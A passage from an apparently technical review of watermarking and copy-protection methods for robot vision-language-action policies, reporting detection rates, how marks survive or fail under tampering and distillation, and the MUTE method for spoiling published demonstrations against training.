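minimise ‖F(z, o) − y‖² / (2σ²) + λ‖z‖² / 2

F is the owner's model, limited to the commands the robot carries out. The first term measures the mismatch with the recorded commands, and the second penalises unlikely noise. The second term matters because the owner has only part of the output. For example, π0.5 produces 32 numbers per time step, but the arm in LIBERO uses only seven. The formula also includes the robot's observations o, so the owner needs the robot's camera images and instruction as well as its commands.

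The owner then measures how well the recovered noise matches r, and does the same for 32 decoy keys. The score for a run is the number of standard deviations by which the real key's match exceeds the decoys' average, and the owner adds up the scores from several runs. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the real key's total over 16 runs averaged 38.6, while only one wrong key in a thousand reached 11.8.

The table gives the simulation results. RoboTwin is a collection of tasks for two-armed robots. The single-run figure is the probability that a marked run scores higher than an unmarked one. Detection from 16 runs uses a threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

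| Model and tasks | Task success, unmarked | Task success, marked | Single-run score | Detection from 16 runs | Average detection after tampering, 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO | 94% | 96% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | 57% | 53% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96% | 96% | 0.90 | 100% | 84% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 50% | 57% | 0.85 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold came from the decoy keys and was not always reliable for unmarked robots. For LingBot-VA on RoboTwin, it wrongly flagged 2.4% of the groups of 16 unmarked runs, so an owner would want a stricter threshold before accusing anyone. An owner who gives each customer a different key can also identify whose copy leaked. With 33 possible keys, the correct key always ranked first after 16 runs.

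A thief can try to hide the mark by altering the commands before they reach the motors. Clipping and short delays usually left the mark detectable, though the owner sometimes needed more runs. Strong smoothing or added noise hid the mark better on π0.5 in LIBERO. Task success stayed near 95%, but detection fell to 9% with smoothing and 17% with noise, even with 64 runs.

### Stolen weights with new random numbers

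CoNoCo and the secret starting noise can both identify a customer who resells a sealed package. But neither changes the network's weights, so an intruder who copies only the weights can remove either mark by running them with ordinary random numbers. Liu and colleagues tested whether a thief could hide the mark by retraining the weights, and found that it generally stayed detectable unless the robot performed much worse. However, their method assumes that the secret noise generator is still running.

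A mark in the weights doesn't have this weakness. GuardVLA, the method by Sun and colleagues, trains a VLA model on images that all contain the same hidden message. To check a suspect model, the owner temporarily replaces its projector and action head with pre-trained versions that detect the traces the message left in the rest of the network.

In tests on three VLA models in LIBERO, this check gave marked models a confidence of at least 99.7% and unmarked ones at most 0.6%. Confidence stayed close to 100% after the models were trained further on other tasks and after their weights were compressed to four bits each. However, the owner has to connect new parts to the suspect network, which requires its operator's cooperation or a legal order. False accusations are also a concern, because a simpler version of the check, without the special projector, gave an unmarked model a confidence of 98%.

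### Policies trained on the victim's outputs

The table shows which kind of copying each set of experiments covered.

| Method | Stolen policy still running | New policy trained on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Detected in two games | Not tested |
| CoNoCo | Detected while the secret noise was in use | Not tested |
| Secret starting noise | Detected while the secret noise was in use | Not detectable |
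| GuardVLA | Detected | Not tested |

Liu and colleagues trained new policies on actions from marked versions of π0.5 and LingBot-VA. The probability that such a policy scored higher on the detection test than one trained on unmarked actions was 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, no better than guessing. The secret noise is unrelated to the observations, so the new policies have no consistent pattern to learn from it. The same argument applies to CoNoCo, and the paper that introduced it concedes that this kind of copying might evade detection.

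Liu and colleagues also tried a mark that a student could learn. The robot's current state selected one of 20, 80 or 160 fixed changes to the starting noise, so similar situations produced similar changes in the action. The probability rose to between 0.74 and 0.87. But this noise no longer has the ordinary distribution, so a thief could look for the mark. There are also far fewer possible keys.

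GuardVLA remained detectable in one copying test, but the student model in that test learned from the original's internal signals as well as its actions. A customer who can only query a policy can't see those signals.

### Spoiling published demonstrations

*Benchmarking Without Teaching* presented MUTE, a method for making published recordings unsuitable for training, in November 2026. MUTE adds the faint, action-encoding noise described earlier, changing each colour value by at most four brightness levels. It is meant for owners who want others to test existing policies on their recordings, by comparing predicted actions with the recorded ones, but not to train on them.

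MUTE therefore selects noise patterns that strongly affect the image networks from which new policies start but hardly affect finished policies. It places them on the half of each image to which finished policies respond least. In the LIBERO tests, the noise changed an existing policy's measured error by at most 2%. After training on the altered recordings, SmolVLA's success rate was at most 7% in three LIBERO task groups, compared with 74% to 85% after training on the originals. The protection was weaker on Meta-World, another collection of simulated arm tasks, where success fell from 63% to 33%.

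Simple image processing can undo part of the effect. On the LIBERO group where success had fallen to 7%, reducing the colour depth to three bits before training raised it to 30%, and converting the images to grey raised it to 23%. Converting to grey did not counter a colourless version of the noise, and the success rate was zero. The tests assumed that the thief had no other demonstrations to train on.

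Unlike a watermark, MUTE doesn't let the owner prove that a policy is a copy, and it doesn't protect a deployed policy against queries. It also creates a safety risk, because a developer who unknowingly trains on altered recordings could deploy a robot that fails around people. The paper therefore advises owners to label altered recordings and developers to test their policies on unaltered ones.
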